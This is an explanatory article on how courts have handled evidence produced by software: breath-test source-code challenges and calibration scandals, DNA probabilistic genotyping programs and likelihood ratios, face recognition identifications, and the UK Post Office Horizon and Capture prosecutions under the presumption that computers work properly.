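Requests for the source code became routine, and judges granted them in more than 4,200 cases, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012). A single judge then heard all the challenges together. The drivers had hired a firm called Computer Forensic Services to review the code, which filled more than 1,100 printed pages. The firm concluded that the machines gave valid measurements, and the state called one of the firm's executives as a witness. The drivers turned to other experts, one of whom argued that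 the program could not detect interference from mobile phones, but the judge found his experiments poorly documented.

The drivers did prove one fault. Under one version of the software, anyone who blew very hard had to supply 1.8 litres of air instead of 1.1, so the machine could reject an adequate breath as "deficient". Police could charge a driver who gave no adequate sample with refusing the test. But state laboratory staff had questioned CMI about the change in emails that began in 2006, and had run their own tests. Denning (2013), in *Breath Tests*, wrote that the state "mostly won". The court excluded reports of deficient samples unless other evidence showed that the software was not to blame, but it let prosecutors keep using numerical readings.

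Three justices dissented, mainly because the ruling also stopped drivers from raising the rejected code defects at their own trials. Justice Alan Page pointed out that nobody disputed that phone signals could affect a reading. If an officer had left a phone beside the machine, a jury might want to know that the software could miss the interference. The majority replied that drivers could still call experts on the effects of interference, but not on the program's failure to detect it.

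### Calibration and concealment

New Jersey's next crisis was over calibration rather than software. To calibrate an Alcotest, a state police coordinator heats solutions of known alcohol concentration to 34 degrees Celsius, roughly the temperature of breath, and the machine measures the vapour. If a solution is cooler than the coordinator thinks, its vapour contains less alcohol than it should, and the machine will give later drivers readings that are too high. A defence expert testified that an error of one degree would shift results by seven per cent, enough to lift a true reading of 0.075 over the limit. Coordinators therefore had to check each solution with a thermometer whose accuracy they could trace to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency.

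In 2016 prosecutors charged a coordinator, Marc Dennis, with skipping this check and falsely certifying that he had done it. The allegation concerned three machines, but police had tested 20,667 people on machines he had calibrated. The state also took the question of whether the results were reliable to court, where it argued that the thermometer was redundant because two other probes measured the temperature. Draeger had made and calibrated both probes, and Brettell, who had designed the procedure, testified that he added an independent thermometer in case an error in Draeger's laboratory spread through the whole programme.

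The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) held that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. The judges objected that nobody could say how large the error might be, though they did not find that any particular driver's reading was wrong. By then, courts had found drivers guilty in more than 13,000 of the cases, according to a later order of the same court (2019).

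In Massachusetts, a challenge that began with source code revealed a problem with calibration. In 2013 a group of drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110's code, among other things, and two years later the state's highest court ruled that they could have a hearing on its reliability. The litigation grew to about 600 cases and expanded to a newer model, the Alcotest 9510. The judge in charge ordered the Office of Alcohol Testing, a unit of the state police laboratory, to hand over all its calibration worksheets. In February 2017 he ruled that the 9510 could produce reliable results, but that the office had no written calibration procedure until September 2014. Staff had passed the method on by "word of mouth around the lab".

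That August, after an employee of the office testified in a single drunk-driving case, the judge in that case found that the office had withheld records of failed calibrations. At about the same time, defendants in the main litigation obtained many more through a public-records request. The office had given the court 1,976 worksheets, 11 of which recorded failures, and had withheld another 432 that all recorded failures. The failure rate was about 0.6 per cent in the disclosed worksheets and about 18 per cent when the withheld ones were included.

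The office's supervisor told state investigators that the failures were irrelevant because no machine went into use until it had passed. That would be a reasonable argument to make in court, but the defence could not answer it without knowing about the failures, and prosecutors did not know about them either.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023) made relief available to about 27,000 people. Hallinan had admitted the facts in 2013 after her lawyer told her that a reading of 0.23 made the case unwinnable. The court held that defendants like her no longer had to prove official misconduct, and it barred their breath results from any new trial. They must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known of the misconduct, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update*. The Massachusetts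 Appeals Court let one defendant withdraw an admission in 2024, but in 2025 it denied relief to another, who had crashed into a house and admitted drinking.

### Was reading the code worth it?

Far more cases failed because of calibration and concealment than because of faults in code. But the totals in *Cassidy* and *Hallinan* count results that courts could no longer trust, and nobody knows how many were wrong. The memory fault in New Jersey could produce wrong figures, but only for drivers who gave a third sample, perhaps one in twenty under the proper tolerance. The doubled tolerance belongs partly to both groups, because an official chose it and Draeger implemented it in software.

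The case against code review is strongest in Minnesota. MPR News' *Minn. court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (2012) reported that more than 4,000 prosecutions stalled there. Yet the drivers' own reviewer supported the machine's measurements. In New Jersey, most first offenders' sentences were on hold for about two years, but both firms that reviewed the code overlooked the fuel-cell adjustment.

However, the New Jersey review uncovered an error that ordinary testing would probably not have found, and the dispute over the code led to the programmer testifying. In Massachusetts, a challenge to source code led indirectly to the discovery of the hidden worksheets. Even a review that finds no errors is useful, because it gives judges a better reason to trust a machine than its maker's assurances.

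Much of the expense came from reviewing the software after police had started using it, since one independent review of each version beforehand could serve every later case. The court in *Chun* declined the parties' request to appoint a firm to review future versions. A single review cannot settle calibration, because it depends on what a particular person did to a particular machine on a particular day.

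### The safeguards breath testing acquired

The Alcotest flushes each breath out of its chamber after measuring it, so nobody can retest the sample. Drivers depend instead on checks that officials carry out before and during the test, each of which can miss something.

| Safeguard | How it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A public authority approves a model before police use it. In Minnesota, prosecutors can then present its results without an expert | A later software change, such as the one that made the Intoxilyzer reject hard blows |
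| Calibration records | Technicians test the machine on solutions of known strength and certify the results. New Jersey's machines also measure a known sample before and after each driver's test | A false certificate or a withheld failure |
| Duplicate samples | The driver blows at least twice, and the machine compares the readings | An error that affects both breaths equally, such as a bad calibration |
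| Certified operators | In New Jersey a trained officer watches the driver for twenty minutes beforehand, because traces of alcohol in the mouth can inflate a reading | A fault inside the machine |

Breath test operators are still trained. The Massachusetts State Police Crime Laboratory's *Breath Test Operator's Manual* (2026) requires officers to pass a written exam and complete a training test on the Alcotest 9510.

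The court in *Chun* rejected a Confrontation Clause objection to the machine's printout, but it gave drivers other ways to check the result. Prosecutors must disclose twelve documents about the machine and its operation, and the operator must be available to testify. Each printout must identify the software version, and Draeger must offer defence lawyers training similar to what police receive.

These rights depend on honest records. After *Cassidy*, New Jersey's judges urged the state to have coordinators write down each thermometer reading, because a signature alone had proved too easy to give. Massachusetts went further. Its courts excluded Alcotest 9510 results until April 2019. By then, the testing office had applied for accreditation by an outside body, trained its staff to recognise evidence that might help a defendant, and adopted new disclosure rules. It also had to expand an online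 portal so that defence lawyers could look up breath-test records.

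## What happens when software judges DNA or faces?

A technician can check a breath analyser with a solution of known strength, but nobody can check a DNA program's answer about a crime-scene sample as directly, because the court is still trying to find out whose DNA the sample contains.

Forensic laboratories compare people's DNA at a fixed set of places, called loci. At each locus a person inherits one variant, or allele, from each parent, and the two can differ in length. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, sorts the copies by length and plots them as peaks on a chart. DNA from one person produces at most two peaks at each locus, so an analyst can read off the alleles and compare them with a suspect's.

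Mixtures are harder to read. Two people who share an allele contribute to the same peak, and the copying process adds small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones. In a very small sample, an allele may fail to show up (drop-out), or a stray fragment of DNA may add one (drop-in).

Laboratories traditionally ignored peaks below a set height, which is cautious but discards information. Chief Judge DiFiore's opinion in *People v Wakefield* (2022) gives an example. A New York jury had convicted John Wakefield of strangling a man with an amplifier cord. In the DNA mixture from the back of the victim's shirt collar, the state police laboratory could use only 4 of 15 loci. It calculated that about one person in 1,088 would fit the mixture.

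Probabilistic genotyping software is designed to use more of the data. Semi-continuous programs consider which alleles are present but not how high the peaks are, as the trial court explained in *People v Wakefield* (2015). Fully continuous programs also use the heights. They test a vast number of combinations of possible contributors and proportions, and give more weight to those that would explain the chart well. TrueAllele, a fully continuous program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, produced a figure of 170 quintillion for the same shirt collar.

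### What a likelihood ratio means

That figure is a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the evidence:

LR = P(evidence | suspect contributed) / P(evidence | an unknown person contributed)

A ratio above 1 supports the first explanation, and a ratio below 1 supports the second. It does not give the probability that the suspect contributed, because that also depends on the other evidence in the case. The two combine like this:

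posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose the other evidence leaves 1,001 men who are equally likely to have left the DNA, and the suspect is one of them. The prior odds that he left it are 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. A ratio of 100 would raise them only to 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent, even though "100 times more likely" sounds damning.

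Judges sometimes mistake a likelihood ratio for posterior odds. The *Wakefield* opinion says it was 5.88 billion times more probable that the defendant had contributed to the DNA on the cord than that an unrelated person had. That follows from the likelihood ratio only if the two explanations were equally probable before the DNA evidence was considered. The mistake may not matter much when the ratio is in the billions, but it could decide a case when the ratio is 100.

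Even a correct ratio doesn't show how the DNA got there. Wakefield's own expert, the biologist Gary Skuse, agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, but thought something or someone else might have carried it there.

### How an assumption changes the answer

Suppose a victim has alleles 12 and 14 at one locus. A sample from her hand shows both strongly, along with a faint 16. The suspect has 16 and 17, so if he contributed, his 17 must have dropped out. Let *d* be the chance that any one of the second person's alleles drops out, and ignore stutter and drop-in. If the suspect contributed, the probability of this result is *d*(1 − *d*), since his 17 dropped out and his 16 did not.

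An unknown person could have produced the same chart with two copies of 16, with a 16 and an allele hidden under the victim's peaks, or with a 16 and another allele that dropped out. If 10 per cent of alleles in the population are 16 and 30 per cent are 12 or 14, those combinations have frequencies of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.12. The probability of the chart is then 0.01(1 − *d*²) + 0.06(1 − *d*) + 0.12*d*(1 − *d*).

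| Assumed chance of drop-out | Probability if the suspect contributed | Probability if an unknown person did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0706 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0747 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.0675 | 3.7 |

The same peaks count in the suspect's favour in the top row and against him in the bottom one. Ratios from separate loci multiply, so small differences grow quickly. With ten loci like this one, the combined ratio is about 6 if the chance of drop-out is 10 per cent and about 490,000 if it is 50 per cent.

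Real programs are more sophisticated. For example, a continuous program can use peak heights to estimate how likely drop-out is. But its developers had to decide how to model drop-out, stutter and other effects, and its users still supply some settings, such as the number of contributors.

### Two programs and one set of fingernail scrapings

In October 2011 somebody strangled twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips at his home in Potsdam, New York. The police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother. As the trial judge, Felix Catena, recounted in *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016), the police took dozens of DNA samples. The laboratory excluded Hillary as a contributor to every sample it could compare, except for scrapings from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand, where it could neither include nor exclude him.

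In 2013, the state police laboratory sent the fingernail data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program gave inconclusive results. Prosecutors charged Hillary anyway, then turned to John Buckleton, a developer of the rival program STRmix. In the first email to Buckleton, the prosecutor wrote that the profile appeared to be consistent with the defendant and asked for a statistical weight. The STRmix developers' own account, *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, reports a likelihood ratio of 526,000, or at least 335,000 after allowing for uncertainty.

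The sample contained roughly a hundred times as much of the boy's DNA as of anyone else's, so the second person's peaks were small enough to confuse with stutter. Cybergenetics said in a 2016 presentation that an earlier STRmix result had fallen from ten million to ten thousand when STRmix's developers removed one kind of stutter peak. Cybergenetics had a commercial interest in making its competitor look unstable, but Buckleton's testimony also showed that much depended on his choices.

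STRmix needs six settings that reflect how a particular laboratory's equipment behaves. The New York State Police had never done the internal validation tests that would supply them, so Buckleton took data from other sources. He used stutter data that he admitted "did not serve the purpose". He also set the rate of drop-in to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary by making it more plausible that the matching peaks were strays. Buckleton was open about this, calling it "next best practice", and said he believed the program would tolerate any inaccuracies.

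Catena found STRmix generally accepted among scientists but excluded its results in this case, because the laboratory that generated the data had not validated the program for its own work. Hillary chose trial by judge, and Catena acquitted him on 28 September 2016. In its announcement, *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016), Cybergenetics said that using all the data "showed he wasn't there", a stronger claim than the "inconclusive" in Catena's decision.

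No witness could have told from the two answers which program was right. Buckleton and Cybergenetics could each explain their own settings, but neither knew whose DNA was under the boy's fingernails. The size of STRmix's ratio did not show that it was right, because a program with bad settings can produce a large number as easily as one with good settings. Agreement between the programs would not have settled the matter either, because both might have misread the same stutter. A court needed a record of how each program performed on known mixtures as lopsided as this one, made with the same laboratory's equipment, and no such record existed for STRmix.

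### Who may read the code?

Wakefield's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code twice, first to argue that the program failed New York's test for new methods, which is general acceptance among scientists, and then to confront the program at trial. Mark Perlin, Cybergenetics' founder, said the code was a trade secret and that nobody needed it to find out whether the program was reliable.

New York's highest court upheld the conviction unanimously, but its judges split four to three over the software. The majority relied on about 25 validation studies, approval by state regulators, and the program's use elsewhere. It also faulted the defence for never filing a motion to show why it needed the source code. The majority went further than most courts by holding that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. But it thought that Perlin's testimony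 was enough to satisfy the right to confrontation, and that source code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined".

Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the other three, would have excluded the TrueAllele results but thought the remaining evidence overwhelming. Three witnesses had said that Wakefield confessed to them. Rivera compared Cybergenetics to a student who writes down the right formula and an answer without showing the working. Perlin had taken part in all the published studies before the court. He also testified that the program had gone through 25 versions and that his team had made no effort to preserve the old ones. Only one of his published studies identified the version tested.

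The majority had a partial answer to the comparison with a student. When a program is tested on a mixture made in the laboratory, testers know who contributed DNA. A good program should give high ratios for those people and low ones for everyone else. But there is no known correct value for the ratio itself, which makes very large figures hard to check. If a program's ratios are sound, no more than about one non-contributor in a million should score a million or higher. Testers can check that, but they cannot make the quintillions of comparisons needed to check a figure of 170 quintillion.

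In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), by contrast, the state's intermediate appeals court ruled that a defendant could have TrueAllele's code for a pre-trial hearing on the program's reliability, under an order protecting the code's confidentiality. Police said they saw Pickett and another man fire into a crowd in Jersey City in 2017. Conventional DNA analysis linked Pickett to a ski mask, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver. A defendant must first show a specific need for the code, and Pickett had done that with a detailed statement from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed two other DNA programs.

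Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert inspect the code under supervision and on camera. The expert could take notes only with pen and paper, and a breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. Adams objected that he needed to run the code as well as read it. The judges pointed out that courts had long used protective orders for trade secrets, including the breath-test code in *Chun*. They were also unimpressed that eighteen courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code, calling those decisions a "house of cards" because many had relied on an early Pennsylvania ruling without examining it.

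Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. They argued that judges elsewhere had heard experts cross-examined on the question and had still found the code unnecessary, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Perlin told the magazine that software pirates can easily copy text files, and that nobody learns how a car works by reading its blueprints: "Lawyers read, scientists test." His trade-secret argument is weaker than his argument for testing, since the makers of STRmix, a competing program, have never made a trade-secret claim, according to the magazine. The history of coding errors gives some support to the argument for testing.

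### What inspection found

New York City's medical examiner developed its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. Judges disagreed about it from early on. One in Brooklyn excluded its results in 2015, according to a later decision on FindLaw. The office fought to keep the code secret, but a federal judge ordered it to show the code to the defence, and the news organisation ProPublica later got the code made public.

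Adams found a function in FST that the program's published descriptions did not mention. It dropped a locus from the calculation, without telling the user, if the combined frequency of the alleles observed there was above 0.97. A dropped locus might have favoured the defendant. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists who filed a brief in *Pickett*, said the function tended to overstate the evidence of guilt. The medical examiner's office announced that it would phase FST out.

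Buckleton and his colleagues called the same function "minor and largely innocuous" and said that they had rediscovered it by testing. Testing can therefore find such a function, but the office's own tests had not revealed this one before it used FST on real cases. In *People v. Williams* (2020), a narrow majority of New York's highest court held that a judge should not have admitted FST's output without a full hearing, as *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) recounts. In 2022, a New Jersey appeals court reversed a man's convictions because prosecutors had not shown that scientists generally accepted FST, according to a case summary by Midpage.

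The best-known STRmix error came to light in Queensland, Australia, in March 2015. Heimdahl and Matthews say it affected 60 criminal cases and that the authorities had to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. The faulty code had been in use since 2012. In *Pickett*, the Appellate Division acknowledges that testing, not code review, first detected STRmix's errors. But critics often cite the Queensland episode as proof that outsiders need to read source code, and the court does so itself earlier in the opinion.

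In a reply to the ruling, STRmix (2021) said that none of its coding errors had been found through code review or had affected a criminal trial. Its developers check new versions by examining detailed outputs from the program rather than relying on reading the code, as Taylor (2017) explained in *A "Source" of Error*. Roth notes that the errors STRmix had disclosed could have made matches look weaker than they were, but not stronger. Adams, however, said that his own review in 2015 had identified potential problems that he could not have learned about any other way.

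These cases suggest that reading the code and testing the software work best together. Testing can reveal an error that nobody would spot among thousands of lines of code, but only if somebody tries the kind of sample that triggers it. FST's hidden function operated only above a particular threshold, and the Alcotest's memory fault appeared only when a driver gave a third breath. A reviewer who finds such a threshold in the code can tell the testers which samples to try. Shared data also need checking. According to Welton, the FBI discovered in 2015 that PopStats, a DNA statistics program, had contained an error since 1999, with implications for thousands of cases.

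### The limits of published validation

Both sides in these disputes cite a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST, a group of scientists who advised the White House. PCAST thought the programs were a major improvement on analysts' subjective judgments, but it wanted scientists unconnected to the developers to check whether the methods were valid and the software carried them out correctly. It considered the published evidence adequate only for a limited range of samples, up to mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. In the Hillary sample, the smaller share was about 1 per cent.

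*Pickett* shows how far TrueAllele fell short of PCAST's standard of independence. By 2021 the program had been through 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. His involvement does not make the results wrong, and the majority in *Wakefield* pointed out that journals had disclosed his interest and that some laboratories had run studies without him. But police laboratories that have paid for a program have their own reasons to want it to succeed.

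STRmix's developers responded to PCAST's concern about range in 2018, when Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues pooled results from 31 laboratories for 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. This was far more evidence than PCAST had seen, but the developers led the work themselves.

In 2021 a draft review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded that too little data was publicly available for outsiders to judge how reliable the interpretation of DNA mixtures was, with or without software. Perlin testified in *Wakefield* that most validation studies in forensic science are internal and never published, which helps explain the lack of data. A laboratory may therefore have good reason to trust its results even though a defendant has no way to check them.

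Paul Caneiro, accused of murdering four members of his family, has since asked a New Jersey judge to exclude STRmix's results. The state had already changed its rules so that judges in criminal cases assess a method's reliability directly instead of asking mainly whether scientists accept it. Caneiro's lawyers, led by the public defender's office, argued in their brief (Lerer, 2025) that neither tests on known samples nor a code review by one side's expert could replace independent verification.

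After twelve days of testimony and argument, Judge Marc Lemieux ruled in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025) that STRmix was reliable and that both laboratories in the case had reliably implemented it and applied it to the samples. He gave little weight to the defence's computer scientists, who said that a full review of the software was essential but had not completed one for the hearing.

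At least in New Jersey, prosecutors cannot rely on earlier rulings to avoid such a hearing. In 2026 the state's supreme court ordered a full hearing on fingerprint evidence, which courts had accepted for about a century. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*, the court objected that the federal appeals decisions prosecutors cited predated the PCAST report and could not have considered later research on error rates. The same objection would apply to many early decisions on DNA software.

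### From a list of faces to a suspect

Face recognition usually reaches a courtroom less directly. The software converts a face in a photograph into a list of numbers, then compares it with the faces in a database, such as a collection of police photographs. It returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity score. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, someone will rank first even if the person in the picture is not in the database. The score is not a likelihood ratio, because it does not measure how many other people would resemble the picture just as closely.

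People turn this list into an identification. An analyst picks one of the candidates, not necessarily the first on the list. A detective may then show that person's photograph to a witness alongside photographs of other people. If the witness chooses it, prosecutors can present the witness's identification at trial without mentioning the software. Defense lawyers can cross-examine the witness, but the witness may never have known that a computer was involved.

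The witness's identification does not independently confirm the software's. The software selected the suspect because he looked like the person in the picture, and an honest witness might easily pick him for the same reason. Poor images add to the risk of misidentification. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) cites an experiment by Maria Cuellar and colleagues in which leading programs misidentified people from darker-skinned groups more often than lighter-skinned people when the photographs were degraded.

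In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey detectives investigating an armed robbery sent surveillance footage to the New York City police, whose face recognition search produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs. His lawyers asked for information about the software, the database and the search, and the trial judge refused.

The appeals court that had decided *Pickett* reversed that ruling. It held that the defence was entitled to information about how the program worked, how reliable it was and which photographs it had searched. The court reasoned that the defence could use this information to challenge the witnesses' identifications, which had depended on the search, and to find out whether the software had returned other plausible suspects whom the police never investigated.

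## Who must prove that a computer was working properly?

In the American disputes over breath tests and DNA software, defendants were mostly seeking information. Sometimes nobody at a trial has enough information to tell whether a computer was working properly, and the court must still decide which side that should count against. In England and Wales, a 1984 statute made the party relying on a computer document prove that the computer had worked properly. Since 2000, courts have instead presumed that it did unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under this newer rule, the Post Office helped convict hundreds of its branch managers using figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon.

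### From proof to presumption

The older rule was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the UK Government's consultation paper *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Before using a computer document to prove a fact stated in it, a party had to show that there were "no reasonable grounds for believing" that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any malfunction had not affected the document.

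Judges did not require much proof that a computer was working properly. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, prosecutors relied on till rolls that showed no sale of the goods. The country's highest court accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working. She had no technical training, but she knew how the shop used the tills and had noticed no trouble. In a 1997 drink-driving appeal, the same court accepted a reading from a breath analyser whose clock was wrong, because the clock did not affect the alcohol measurement.

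That year the Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. It also pointed out that a party who receives a printout from someone else's network may not know whether the computers were working. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts relied instead on a presumption they had long applied to devices such as traffic lights and speedometers.

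According to the UK Government, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been functioning correctly. The party relying on the evidence must then prove that it was. Meeting the defendant's threshold can be hard, even though it sounds low, because the other side usually holds the necessary records. Minnesota drivers faced a similar difficulty when they had to say what a breath analyser's source code might reveal before they had seen it.

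The Law Commission's view of computer errors also had a weakness, because some errors look plausible. If an accounting program wrongly reports that a branch is £4,000 short, the shortfall looks exactly like theft, whereas a reported shortfall of £40 million would be an obvious error.

### What section 129 adds

Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 deals with part of the problem. English hearsay law, like the American federal rules, covers only statements by a person, so the Act has a separate provision for factual claims in machine output. If the accuracy of such a claim depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the claim must prove that the information was accurate.

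Suppose a warehouse program reports that forty phones are missing. Prosecutors must prove that staff entered the correct delivery and sales figures, but section 129 does not require them to prove that the program did the subtraction correctly. The section also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

A single system can hold both kinds of evidence. If a clerk records that a customer bought £50 of stamps, the entry is a person's statement, and prosecutors can use it under section 117 of the same Act if it meets the conditions for business records. The program calculates the end-of-day balance, so that figure falls under section 129. Horizon's worst errors were in these balances, and some arose even though staff had entered everything correctly.

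### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999, and it eventually connected about 14,000 branches to a central system supplied by Fujitsu, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. Sub-postmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran the majority of these branches. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If their total was lower, the Post Office usually expected them to make up the difference. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself, although it was the supposed victim of the theft, and it controlled access to the computer records.

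Jo Hamilton ran a village branch in Hampshire where the Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed a shortfall of about £36,000. A Post Office investigator reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft. She had signed accounts that she knew did not balance, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. After a guilty plea like hers, nobody had to prove that the computer was working properly.

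At her trial in 2010, Seema Misra contested the figures by questioning whether Horizon was reliable, but the jury convicted her of theft and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had asked for Fujitsu's fault records and full transaction data, but had obtained only part of this. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and thousands of reports on individual incidents. It could also supply detailed audit data for a branch, but the Post Office often did not ask for it.

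The jury in Misra's case heard from a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system well, whereas the court in the Google Earth pin case had no such witness. But in 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known of bugs and not disclosed them in his evidence to the courts. A knowledgeable witness is of limited use if the defence has no documents to test his answers against.

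The records came out in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. Its 555 claimants included Lee Castleton, a former sub-postmaster who is now suing the Post Office and Fujitsu over an alleged conspiracy to withhold evidence. The parties in *Bates* settled before the judgment on Horizon, according to the court's summary of *Castleton (Appellant/Claimant) and Post Office Limited and another (Respondent/Defendant)*. Mr Justice Fraser still gave that judgment in December 2019. He found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing.

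One fault came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A member of staff recorded an £8,000 cash transfer, and when the screen seemed to freeze, she pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded the transfer again each time, which left a false shortfall of £24,000.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), a public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had referred the cases. According to the CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*, the court found the failures of investigation and disclosure so serious that the prosecutions were "an affront to the conscience of the court". Computer Weekly quotes the court's finding that defendants had been convicted "on the basis that the Horizon data must be correct". The judges also said the Post Office had in effect reversed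 the burden of proof by treating any shortfall Horizon showed as a real loss that the accused had to disprove. They dismissed three other appeals because those convictions did not depend on Horizon.

The UK Government says only that "hundreds" of sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted. The Criminal Cases Review Commission had referred 68 Post Office cases for appeal by the time it called the affair the most widespread miscarriage of justice it had ever reviewed. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute, so people did not have to appeal individually.

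The presumption's share of the blame for this is debatable. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and it broke that duty. Under section 69 it could probably have found someone at Fujitsu to say that the system was working. But somebody would at least have had to ask Fujitsu in every contested case whether it was, and it would have been easier to hold the person who gave a false answer responsible.

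### How a reliable system can produce doubtful evidence

A presumption that computers work is unsafe even if they nearly always do. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fault creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts, and theft by a manager creates a real shortfall in the same proportion. The accounts are then right 99.99 per cent of the time. But 14,000 branches produce 168,000 monthly accounts a year, with about 17 false shortfalls and 17 real ones, so half of all the shortfalls are false.

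If *f* is the rate of faults and *t* is the rate of theft, and the two hardly ever coincide, then:

share of shortfalls that are false = *f* / (*f* + *t*)

| Rate of false shortfalls | False shortfalls a year | Thefts a year | Share of shortfalls that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 168 | 17 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 17 | 9% |

The arithmetic is the same as for DNA. In the middle row, a shortfall is 10,000 times more probable if the manager stole than if she did not, but the odds of theft in any given month were only about 1 to 10,000 before the shortfall. Multiplying the two gives even odds that she stole.

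It would be reasonable to presume that a branch's accounts were right if prosecutors picked branches at random, but they pick those with shortfalls, which is also where the faults are. Real branches also have shortfalls for other innocent reasons, such as miscounted notes, which would make the proportion due to theft even smaller.

A second shortfall at the same branch can be less incriminating than it looks, because a fault that depends on the branch's poor connection, or on how its staff transfer cash, will tend to recur. The chance of a fault in each of two particular months would be one in 100 million only if faults were independent. Distinguishing theft from a recurring fault takes separate evidence of a loss, such as money in the manager's bank account that she cannot explain. In *Hamilton* the judges asked whether there was any such evidence when deciding which convictions had depended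 on Horizon.

### Capture and the limits of the old rule

Bringing back section 69, the obvious remedy, would probably not be enough. The section was still in force when courts convicted branch managers in the cases over Capture, the accounting program that some branches used before Horizon.

The Post Office's counters business designed and supplied the Capture software, according to the CCRC's *Owen, Patricia*. About 2,500 branches used it between 1992 and 1999 (Robinson, 2025, *Major milestone in Post Office scandal as first Capture conviction referred*). Patricia Owen, who managed a branch near Canterbury and died in 2003, denied stealing, but a jury convicted her of five thefts in June 1998. Her solicitors had commissioned a report from a computing consultancy the year before, which identified several faults in the software that users would not necessarily notice.

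Stephen Marston of Bury began using Capture in 1996 under pressure from an area manager. Unexplained shortfalls of between £5,000 and £10,000 soon appeared. The CCRC says he assumed the mistakes were his, spent about £23,000 of his savings to cover the shortfalls, and then inflated the cash figures in his weekly reports. He pleaded guilty on advice that this might keep him out of prison. Section 69 did not help him because he believed the computer.

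After the Horizon scandal drew attention to Capture, the UK government hired the investigators Kroll Associates, who found a reasonable likelihood that the program could have created shortfalls. In *Government Response Investigation Capture Accounting Software*, ministers said they accepted the findings "entirely", but Computer Weekly reported that they refused to legislate to overturn Capture convictions. Each case therefore has to go through the CCRC and the Court of Appeal, and the CCRC says that very little paperwork survives for some of the oldest.

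The CCRC referred Owen's case in October 2025 on the ground that prosecuting her had been an abuse of process, and later referred Marston's. By then it had received 37 applications about pre-Horizon cases. It had turned down eight, referred three and was still reviewing 25. The remaining one turned out to be a Horizon case.

The Post Office is contesting both appeals, although the Law Gazette reports that it accepts that flaws in Capture made convictions relying on it unsafe. The Court of Appeal refused to give it more time in one of them, according to Sky News' *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office bid to delay Capture scandal case* (2026). *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, June 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. The first two appeals were apparently still undecided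 in mid-November, when a third Capture conviction went to the court, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. At the end of that month, the police said their Horizon investigation was focused on 15 suspects.

### The attempt to change the presumption

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The present rule would still apply to evidence that a device merely captures or records. The government's examples were text messages, photographs, reports extracted from mobile phones, and breathalyser readouts.

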